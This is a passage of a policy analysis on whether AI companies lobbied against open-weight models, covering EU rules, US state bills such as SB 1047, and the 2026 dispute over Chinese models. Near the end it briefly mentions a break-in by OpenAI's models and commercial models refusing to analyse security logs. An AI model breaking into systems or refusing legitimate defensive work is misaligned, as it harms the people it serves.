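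Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The final Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models but partly exempts open models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare the technical documentation that others must prepare for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

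The exemption ends where a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text. Meta's largest model of July 2024 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, so

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

which is nearly four times the limit. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure, whether or not the weights are public. (Meta's licence might have failed to qualify for the exemption anyway, because it required very large companies to ask permission.)

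The Act favours open developers below the threshold and, on paper, treats them like closed ones above it. Mistral and its allies obtained a concession for open weights, and closed developers did not obtain a rule that singled them out. Mistral's lobbying does not make the concession regulatory capture, since non-commercial groups also had good reasons to want it. But Mistral weakened its case in February 2024, when the Act had been agreed but not formally adopted, by launching its best model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights and announcing a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that they had been persuaded to protect an open European champion.

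The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Mistral is much smaller than the closed developers that signed, which counts against a possible criticism that they had accepted a burden they could bear more easily than others.

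### The American inquiry into open weights

Under Biden's executive order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, also had to consider whether the United States should restrict open weights. In February 2024, the NTIA asked for comments on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, which it said it would use in a report to the president. This was closed developers' best opportunity yet to ask for a restriction. The NTIA received 332 written comments.

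OpenAI wrote in its comment that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both" open weights and access through an interface. It proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risk and reduce any high risk before release. It wanted cheaper models exempted because the tests could use up a large part of a small developer's budget. OpenAI also backed the voluntary approach of the new US AI Safety Institute, although it had called for licences ten months earlier.

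The proposed assessment was the same for open and closed models, but two points would have made it harder for open ones. OpenAI said that tests of an open model should allow for what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning it. It also said that open developers might be unable to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring. It cited state-backed hackers it had caught with Microsoft's help, whom monitoring could not have stopped if they had been running the model on their own machines. If a model turned out to pose a severe risk, a closed developer might still sell supervised access, but an open developer might have to wait until society had better defences.

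Both points are technically correct, so they are poor evidence of bad faith. They do show how a rule that never mentions open weights could eventually prevent their release. In 2024, OpenAI thought the difference had mattered little so far, because even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky.

Anthropic made a similar argument in an essay on third-party testing published the same week. It wanted outsiders to test powerful models for serious misuse before release, whoever made them, and warned that fully open release of frontier systems might be hard to reconcile with safety. This went further than OpenAI's comment, but Anthropic was predicting what tests might show, not asking for a ban. Microsoft had promised in February to offer open models on its cloud service alongside OpenAI's models. Google was selling access to its best model, Gemini, while giving away the smaller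 Gemma. Meta was the strongest corporate advocate of open release. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them, and that closing American models would not keep them from China.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended most on selling access, wanted the most testing, as one would expect from their commercial interests. But in these documents, neither company asked officials to prohibit open weights.

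At the end of July 2024, the NTIA published a report comparing open models with the alternatives already available. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government not restrict the weights of existing models, collect evidence about new ones, and be ready to act if the risks grew. This outcome does not count as entry-barrier capture under Carpenter and Moss's second requirement, because policy had not moved towards a restriction.

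### The March 2025 submissions

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's best public models. The new Trump administration asked for suggestions for the AI Action Plan it was preparing, and the leading developers replied in March. Their submissions were mostly about helping American AI win, and the word "licensing" had almost disappeared.

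OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws through a voluntary arrangement between companies and the federal government. It also asked for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. It described DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker that the United States has tried to keep out of telephone networks. It argued that DeepSeek's models were risky to use in critical infrastructure because the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate them to cause harm.

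OpenAI's advice on chip exports contained the proposal that drew most attention. It wanted friendly countries to get easier access to American chips if they met certain conditions, including a ban on Chinese-produced equipment, and on models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. News reports described this as a call to ban Chinese models. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was proposing a condition on foreign data centres that wanted American computing power, and that it did not want to stop people from using models like DeepSeek.

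The clarification is a fair reading of the text, but the condition could still have stopped a foreign company from running DeepSeek's free weights on servers with American chips. OpenAI was therefore asking for a trade restriction on some of its strongest open competitors, although it gave security as the reason and the restriction would not have affected American or European open models. Data sent to DeepSeek's own app goes to China, which is a real privacy problem, but a bank that runs the published weights on its own computers doesn't send its data there. For that use, OpenAI's argument about hidden manipulation was stronger than its argument about privacy.

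Anthropic did not ask for such a ban. It wanted the government to be able to test American and foreign models for dangerous abilities, and reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons even when the malicious purpose was obvious. It also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, including a lower limit on what buyers could import without a licence. Google complained that the existing controls overburdened American cloud companies. Like OpenAI, it asked for federal law to override state law. Meta argued that open models were essential to American leadership and warned against export controls on them.

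Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025, when senators were interested in beating China. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed how important it was for American AI not to be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. The Washington Post reported that he thought requiring companies to get government approval before release would be "disastrous". He, Brad Smith of Microsoft and two other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift for some of the executives.

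Open competitors were stronger in 2025 than in 2023, so OpenAI's change of mind about licences is odd if it had wanted them mainly to exclude those competitors. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI followed the politics, since senators of both parties were asking for an agency in 2023 and the people in power in 2025 were not. A less flattering explanation follows from Salop and Scheffman's model. By 2025 an American licence would have bound OpenAI but not DeepSeek, whereas a condition that excluded Chinese models would have restricted DeepSeek but not OpenAI. The public record fits both explanations.

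### The Action Plan and gpt-oss

The administration published its plan in July 2025 and sided with Meta on open weights. The plan said the country needed "leading open models founded on American values" because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide. Developers would still decide whether to publish their models' weights. The government would try to give start-ups and academics better access to computing power and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan also told the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for signs of Communist Party propaganda and censorship, but it did not call for banning them.

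| Company | Request | Form of rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Governments should monitor AI's spread and effects | No limit on release | OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months |
| OpenAI, 2022 | The EU should not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Lighter duties for open and closed developers | The AI Act gave these models separate duties |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A US agency should license models above a threshold | Licensing, testing and audit | No law; a reporting duty lasted until January 2025 |
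| Microsoft, 2023 | The US should license highly capable models and the data centres running them | Licensing | No law |
| Google, 2023 | Existing regulators should oversee AI | Rules by sector | Congress created no AI regulator |
| Mistral, with French and German support, 2023 | The EU should regulate products, not models | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a partial exemption for open models |
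| OpenAI, 2024 | Developers of the costliest models should assess catastrophic risk | Pre-release testing, backed by voluntary standards | The NTIA advised monitoring and no restriction |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The US should test powerful models and tighten chip controls | Government testing; export controls | The plan supported both in general terms, without a duty to submit models |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Allies wanting American chips should exclude risky Chinese models | Condition on exports | The government dropped the tiered export system in May; the plan adopted no ban |
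| Meta, 2025 | The US should support open models and not control their export | No limit on release | The plan endorsed open models |

The table has no clear case of lobbying against open weights in the narrowest sense. OpenAI's 2025 request comes closest, but it singled out a country of origin. The licensing proposals of 2023 and OpenAI's testing proposal of 2024 count in the broader sense, because open developers would have found them harder to meet. Anthropic's support for chip controls counts only in the broadest sense. None of the more demanding requests became law, so critics have evidence of attempts at most, and only if the companies knew they were working against the public interest.

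Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. On 5 August 2025, two weeks after the Action Plan, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model had 117 billion parameters and could run on a single high-end chip, and the smaller could run on a good laptop. The licence let companies use, alter and sell them almost without restriction.

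Before the release, OpenAI ran the kind of test it had recommended to the NTIA. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as they could at biology and hacking, and concluded that it still did not reach the level the company classed as high risk. This is fair evidence that an open developer could follow the 2024 proposal and still release its model, at least if the model was somewhat behind the frontier and the developer had OpenAI's money. Releasing the weights cost OpenAI little in sales, since two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model whose weights it kept private.

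## Who backed and who fought the state frontier-model bills

US state bills test the capture charge better than congressional testimony does, because companies had to take a position on a fixed text. If closed developers wanted rules that shut out open rivals, they should have backed the bills that were hardest on published weights. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, alarmed open-weight developers the most. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

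### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers had duties at three stages:

1. Before training, they had to protect the model against intruders, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol saying how they would test it and manage severe risks.
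2. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. They could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.
3. From 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year, and they had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

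No open-weight model at the time clearly crossed the compute threshold. Meta had trained its largest with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture firm also known as a16z, cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Meta's model would have crossed the threshold in under nine months, so Meta had good reason to expect the bill to cover its next model.

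### Shutdown and modified copies

Open-weight developers objected most to the duties on shutdown and modified copies. In a May 2024 coalition letter, the software trade association SIIA (2024) complained that developers would have to build in a full shutdown capability and might be liable for uses they couldn't control.

Wiener said the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that the text set this limit for copies of a model but not for the original. On that reading, no open-weight developer could have complied. The final bill fixed this by defining a full shutdown as covering only models and copies "controlled by" the developer.

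The duties on modified copies were harder to fix. The bill called these copies "covered model derivatives", a term that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk either, even though Meta cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Meta also could not use its licence to pass the liability on to those people, because the bill voided any such term.

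Someone who fine-tuned a model took over responsibility for it, as the developer of a new model, only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The cost condition was one of the August amendments, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. It reassured start-ups and researchers who adapt open models, but did much less for the companies that publish them. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so Meta could still have been responsible for the kind of alteration that worried it.

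The final definition was also muddled. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left out cheaper fine-tuning altogether. This was probably a drafting error, since another clause required developers to test for the effects of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A court might have had to decide which reading applied.

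Other parts of the bill were less burdensome for open release. It excluded harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. This exclusion was a rough test of marginal risk, though it did not count what people could already get from other models covered by the bill. "Reasonable care" is also a familiar legal standard that doesn't make a company liable for everything that goes wrong. A developer would have had a decent defence if it had fine-tuned its own model as an attacker might, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss, and found no serious danger.

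Wiener was right when he told Meta that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". Meta was also right that the bill would have exposed it to a legal risk that a closed developer could reduce by monitoring its customers.

### Meta, a16z and the open-source groups

Meta objected in June 2024 that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required tests for which no benchmarks existed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Critics feared that liability would discourage Meta from publishing weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* says this would particularly hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train a model from scratch.

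Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote that they supported the bill's aims but wanted changes to keep it from harming the open-source community. Their letter is better evidence of a real problem than Meta's, since Mozilla and EleutherAI had no frontier model to protect. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar point in a letter published by the committee's Democrats and repeated the recent federal advice to monitor open weights for now.

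Andreessen Horowitz's letter mixed good arguments with weak ones. Besides the shutdown problem, the firm pointed out that the draft set up a committee to write guidelines for open-source models, and that these guidelines could only add to the existing duties. But it also said that at least three existing models, including Meta's, already exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. That limit applied to the computation used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, not to train a new one. The firm also argued that start-ups would cross the $100 million line because many had raised more than that from investors, but a company can raise that much without spending it all on computation for a single model.

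### The closed developers' letters

Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator presented California's bill as a way for market leaders to protect themselves. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. A legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and IBM as opposed outright.

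Anthropic (2024) wrote on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It wanted to:

- stop the state from suing over the quality of a safety plan before any harm had occurred;
- abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new agency that would oversee developers;
- drop a duty on cloud companies to check who their large customers were;
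- allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

All these changes would have made the law less burdensome for Meta as well as Anthropic. An incumbent that wanted to burden its rivals as much as possible would have requested the opposite.

But Anthropic also proposed a liability rule that mattered a great deal to open developers, and called it the core of its proposal. If a flaw in a developer's safety plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone downstream had partly caused it. Anthropic justified this by saying that an AI model, unlike a laptop, can in principle be trained to avoid helping with an attack. This argument is weaker for open weights, because users can remove the training. Anthropic's letter doesn't discuss that difficulty or mention open models.

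A critic could therefore say that Anthropic tried to remove the clauses it disliked while proposing one that threatened its open competitors more than itself. This is probably the best evidence for the charge in the SB 1047 record, but it is weak. Anthropic would have faced the same liability for its own models, and SIIA had already complained in May that the bill might make developers liable for downstream uses. Someone who sincerely believed that developers should prevent catastrophic misuse might have proposed the same rule.

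### Amendments, votes and a cool endorsement

The legislature amended the bill in mid-August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and criminal penalties for false statements, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with a seat for someone from the open-source community. Wiener said he had tried to accommodate that community.

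On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what his company had wanted. Anthropic (2024) now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It thought that companies like itself could manage the burden and that the bill would largely exempt smaller ones. It remained concerned about the audits and the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred.

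OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day in a letter arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because their dangers affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It mentioned open models only to say that balancing them against closed ones involved trade-offs best left to federal authorities. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was a little unfair, since the letter did object to state agencies enforcing it. But fifteen months earlier OpenAI had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, which would have been stricter than the bill.

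OpenAI's opposition is hard to explain if it mainly wanted to block open competitors. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google already had safety plans similar to those the bill required, so complying would have cost them relatively little. Meta risked being unable to publish its best model. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the bill could have raised a rival's costs much more than OpenAI's. OpenAI may have hoped for a federal law that suited it better, or feared lawsuits over its own models more than it feared competition from Meta.

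Elon Musk, whose company xAI sold access to its models and had published the weights of an early one, said in late August that California should probably pass the bill. Musk was suing OpenAI, but the bill would have bound xAI too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), asked Newsom to veto it, as did eight of California's members of Congress, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

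### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data, and that they applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted a law based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

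He rejected part of the industry's case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He also said that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing, which contradicted OpenAI's main argument.

Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention open weights in his message vetoing SB 1047. A law written to meet his objection to the bill's threshold could have been worse for small open developers, since it would have judged every model by its dangers and might have covered models that the bill exempted because they were cheap to train.

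If the veto was a case of capture, it could only be corrosive capture, because the bill failed. Nearly all the large companies lobbied to defeat or weaken the bill. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the public would have been better off with the law and that the lobbying, rather than Newsom's own doubts about the threshold, made an appreciable difference.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

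After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53. According to Wiener's office, the bill wrote into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no general ban on releasing a risky model, no audit requirement and no special liability for modified copies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the July draft, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

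SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, so a company that publishes its weights on purpose doesn't break the law. Anthropic's later federal proposals, by contrast, could turn a duty to protect weights into a ban on publishing them.

Anthropic endorsed the bill about three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him in August to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed the European code of practice or had a safety agreement with the federal government. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the law's provisions for co-ordinating with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups continued to criticise it. Andreessen Horowitz argued that states should regulate harmful uses of AI and that rules on development would burden start-ups, although most of the law's duties would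 not apply to a start-up with modest revenue.

New York's RAISE Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also treated expensive models distilled from frontier models as frontier models themselves. It exempted universities doing academic research but not companies that published their weights.

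Jack Clark said that month that Anthropic had no official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. This is awkward for the charge, since a company trying to burden smaller rivals would hardly complain on their behalf. (The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it did not apply to small companies in the first place.)

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases, which had been the hardest part for open-weight developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result while asking for a federal law. Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill, and a political committee funded by the firm and by OpenAI's president campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress.

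### Massachusetts divides the closed developers

The next proposals went further. On 23 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that included AI safety rules (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). The rules would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

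*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the Massachusetts proposal as the strictest in any state, which would make it stricter than Illinois's SB 315 of the same month. Anthropic backed the Senate's version, while OpenAI preferred a different version and Google sided with OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) also reports the split.

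An evaluation every four months suits closed models better than open ones, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights if a later evaluation finds a danger that an earlier one missed. In that respect, Anthropic's support is consistent with the charge that safety advocacy serves incumbents. But Google and OpenAI opposed the rule, even though they could also have afforded the evaluators and would have shared any gain from holding back open rivals.

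Two California bills from the same period, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt with who should check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The non-profit Fathom sponsored it. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on their conduct and independence. Neither bill regulated the publication of weights, but SB 813 could still have favoured closed developers if the certifiers had insisted on monitoring users, because open developers could not then have earned the legal protection.

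### What the positions suggest

| Bill | Main demand | In favour | Against, or wanting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early summer 2024 | Safety plans, testing, shutdown, liability and a new agency | Safety groups | Meta, Google, IBM, a16z, Anthropic |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Much the same, with weaker enforcement and no new division | Safety groups, Musk; Anthropic leaned in favour | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z, chambers of commerce |
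| SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic; OpenAI and Meta welcomed the signed law | a16z, trade groups; OpenAI asked for changes beforehand |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | A ban on risky releases, later replaced by rules like SB 53's | OpenAI and Anthropic, once softened | a16z; Anthropic had concerns about the first version |
| Massachusetts Senate bill, 2026 | Independent evaluation every four months | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google |

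OpenAI's and Google's conduct does not fit the charge. SB 1047 was their best chance to create a legal obstacle for Meta, and they opposed it alongside Meta. Their record looks more like an attempt to keep regulation light for everyone, as Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected. Anthropic fits the charge better. It proposed that SB 1047 make developers share liability for downstream misuse, and it backed the strictest rule in Massachusetts. But it also asked for changes to SB 1047 that would have helped its competitors, and open-weight developers can comply with SB 53, the law it endorsed most clearly.

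When a company endorses a bill after legislators remove the parts it opposed, its support is hard to interpret. Its objections may have been reasonable. It may instead have used the promise of its support to weaken the law, which would be closer to corrosive capture. Or the law may require only what the company already does, the tactic that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. A company also risks little by endorsing a bill that is about to pass anyway, and it may earn goodwill.

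The timing and content of a company's requests help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic published its conditions for SB 1047 a month before the final votes and moved towards support after getting only some of them, so it seems not to have merely joined the winning side. OpenAI supported the RAISE Act after the strictest provisions had been removed, so its support is much weaker evidence of what it wanted.

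A stricter bill is a better test of a company's motives, because a company that endorsed weak rules only to avoid strong ones should oppose it. OpenAI objected in Massachusetts, while Anthropic did not. But Anthropic's support would matter less if Congress overrode the states. A House discussion draft from June 2026 would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic's own draft federal bill, which leaked two months after the Massachusetts vote, would also have overridden state laws.

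## The 2026 fight over Chinese open-weight models

The state bills distinguished developers by their spending or the amount of computation they used. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington were more concerned with developers' nationality, because Chinese companies by then published most of the strongest open-weight models. Some officials wanted to stop American businesses from using those models. Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting this too, and Lambert called the campaign over distillation regulatory capture. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly asked for a ban that summer, and most of the evidence that they sought restrictions privately comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

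### Distillation and the June export controls

Anthropic complained that Chinese developers were training cheap models on Claude's answers through "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. It accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, among others, as Punto Informatico's *Big Tech USA contro il ban dei modelli AI open source* reports. Critics replied that distillation is a normal part of AI development. They also thought Anthropic was poorly placed to complain because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, though the settlement has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

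The government's most drastic action that summer was against Anthropic. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* gives the dates. On 12 June, a few days after Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to them. The department's letter required an export licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the models. A second letter on 26 June made an exception for "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Axios reports that the White House had pointed out a security vulnerability and that Anthropic had disputed how serious it was. Because Commerce published neither letter, outsiders have only second-hand accounts of its legal reasoning.

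The episode is evidence against a simple version of the capture charge, since a company that controlled its regulator would be unlikely to let it withdraw the company's best models for nearly three weeks. The episode also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if their government could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. In mid-June the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which US government evaluators judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. A business that had lost access to Fable could download a copy of GLM-5.2 that neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch off.

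### Kimi K3 and the revival of old proposals

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Mondaq, it was the first Chinese model to lead a major coding leaderboard, placing above both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But British and American government testers found it well behind the leading models at hacking. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and the argument over banning the model started before that date.

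The following week, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that K3 had revived interest in restricting Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The president could order that American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
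- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish an advisory that discouraged companies from using the models.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains to write rules against Chinese open-weight models.

One unnamed source close to the administration described all of these except the supply-chain rules. Another unnamed source said Commerce had circulated a draft of those rules. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had killed all four, but some of those colleagues had since left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Neither the White House nor Commerce answered Axios's request for comment.

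The hosting order would probably have done the most damage to open-weight developers. No cloud company can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaw, so most would have stopped offering Chinese ones. The Entity List mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company. Someone who downloads a public file supplies the company with nothing, so a listing would restrict access less than Axios suggests when it says that one would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 in July to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models. A listing could still end paid services and technical co-operation, and it would worry many companies' lawyers.

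The most damaging claim about the closed developers is in the same Axios article, which reports that leading AI laboratories "or their allies" had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If OpenAI or Anthropic did this, they were lobbying against open weights in the narrowest sense and going well beyond their public submissions of 2024 and 2025. But the claim comes from a single unnamed source close to the administration, who also warned that the restrictions under discussion would have a chilling effect. Axios does not identify the laboratories or the allies, and the allies might have been researchers or campaigners acting on their own.

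Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, made a similar accusation under his own name. He wrote on X on the Sunday after K3's release that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He called them a duopoly, which suggests that he meant OpenAI and Anthropic, and said they had "laid their cards on the table". Sacks was in a good position to hear what companies were asking for, which gives his accusation some weight, but the passages Axios quotes do not identify a particular request, so little in them can be checked.

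Serving officials made a narrower complaint. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation was vital to open innovation but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" was unacceptable. He accused Moonshot of copying Fable in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose conduct amounted to theft.

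The timing of the two releases makes the accusation against Moonshot harder to assess. Fable had been on sale for only a few days in June and for the 15 days before K3 appeared. A distiller with many accounts could have collected a lot of answers in that time, but would have had little time to train a large model on them. If Moonshot used Fable, it probably did so late in K3's training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's models.

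### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X, on 24 July, to share an open letter against restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day, listed 32, including OpenAI. Google joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

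By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an updated copy, lists Amazon, Intel and SpaceX among the signatories, along with Atreides Management, Gavin Baker's investment firm, and Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter business. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign.

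The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers better access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted that some attempts to extract value from closed models were unlawful, and wanted officials to address these with targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping limits on distillation. They asked for less than the news coverage suggested, and did not mention China or any particular bill.

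The word "premature" allows for later restrictions, and the letter supports protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A company could sign it and still favour mandatory testing, sanctions on Moonshot or a ban on Chinese models in government offices. OpenAI's signature is therefore better evidence that it did not want to be known for opposing open weights than of what it wanted done to its Chinese competitors, for which it is weak evidence.

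OpenAI may also have had a selfish reason to oppose a ban. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that the company feared having the government decide which models may be sold. Brockman told her that OpenAI had worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, shortly after Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market. If officials could ban Moonshot's models, they might find it easier to interfere with OpenAI's. Forlini doubts that any of the companies was fully candid, since all had business reasons for their positions.

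The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face had just shown that open weights can help defenders in an emergency. When it tried to analyse the logs of the July break-in, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it ran GLM-5.2 itself. A closed developer could prevent such refusals by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

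In August, nearly 200 start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association sent the US government a separate letter opposing limits on American companies' use of Chinese models. People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) presented the letter as a vote of confidence in China's open-source AI. The newspaper's enthusiasm is unsurprising because it belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, but the start-ups do need cheap models.

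### Amodei's alternative to a ban

Anthropic published a reply from Amodei on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

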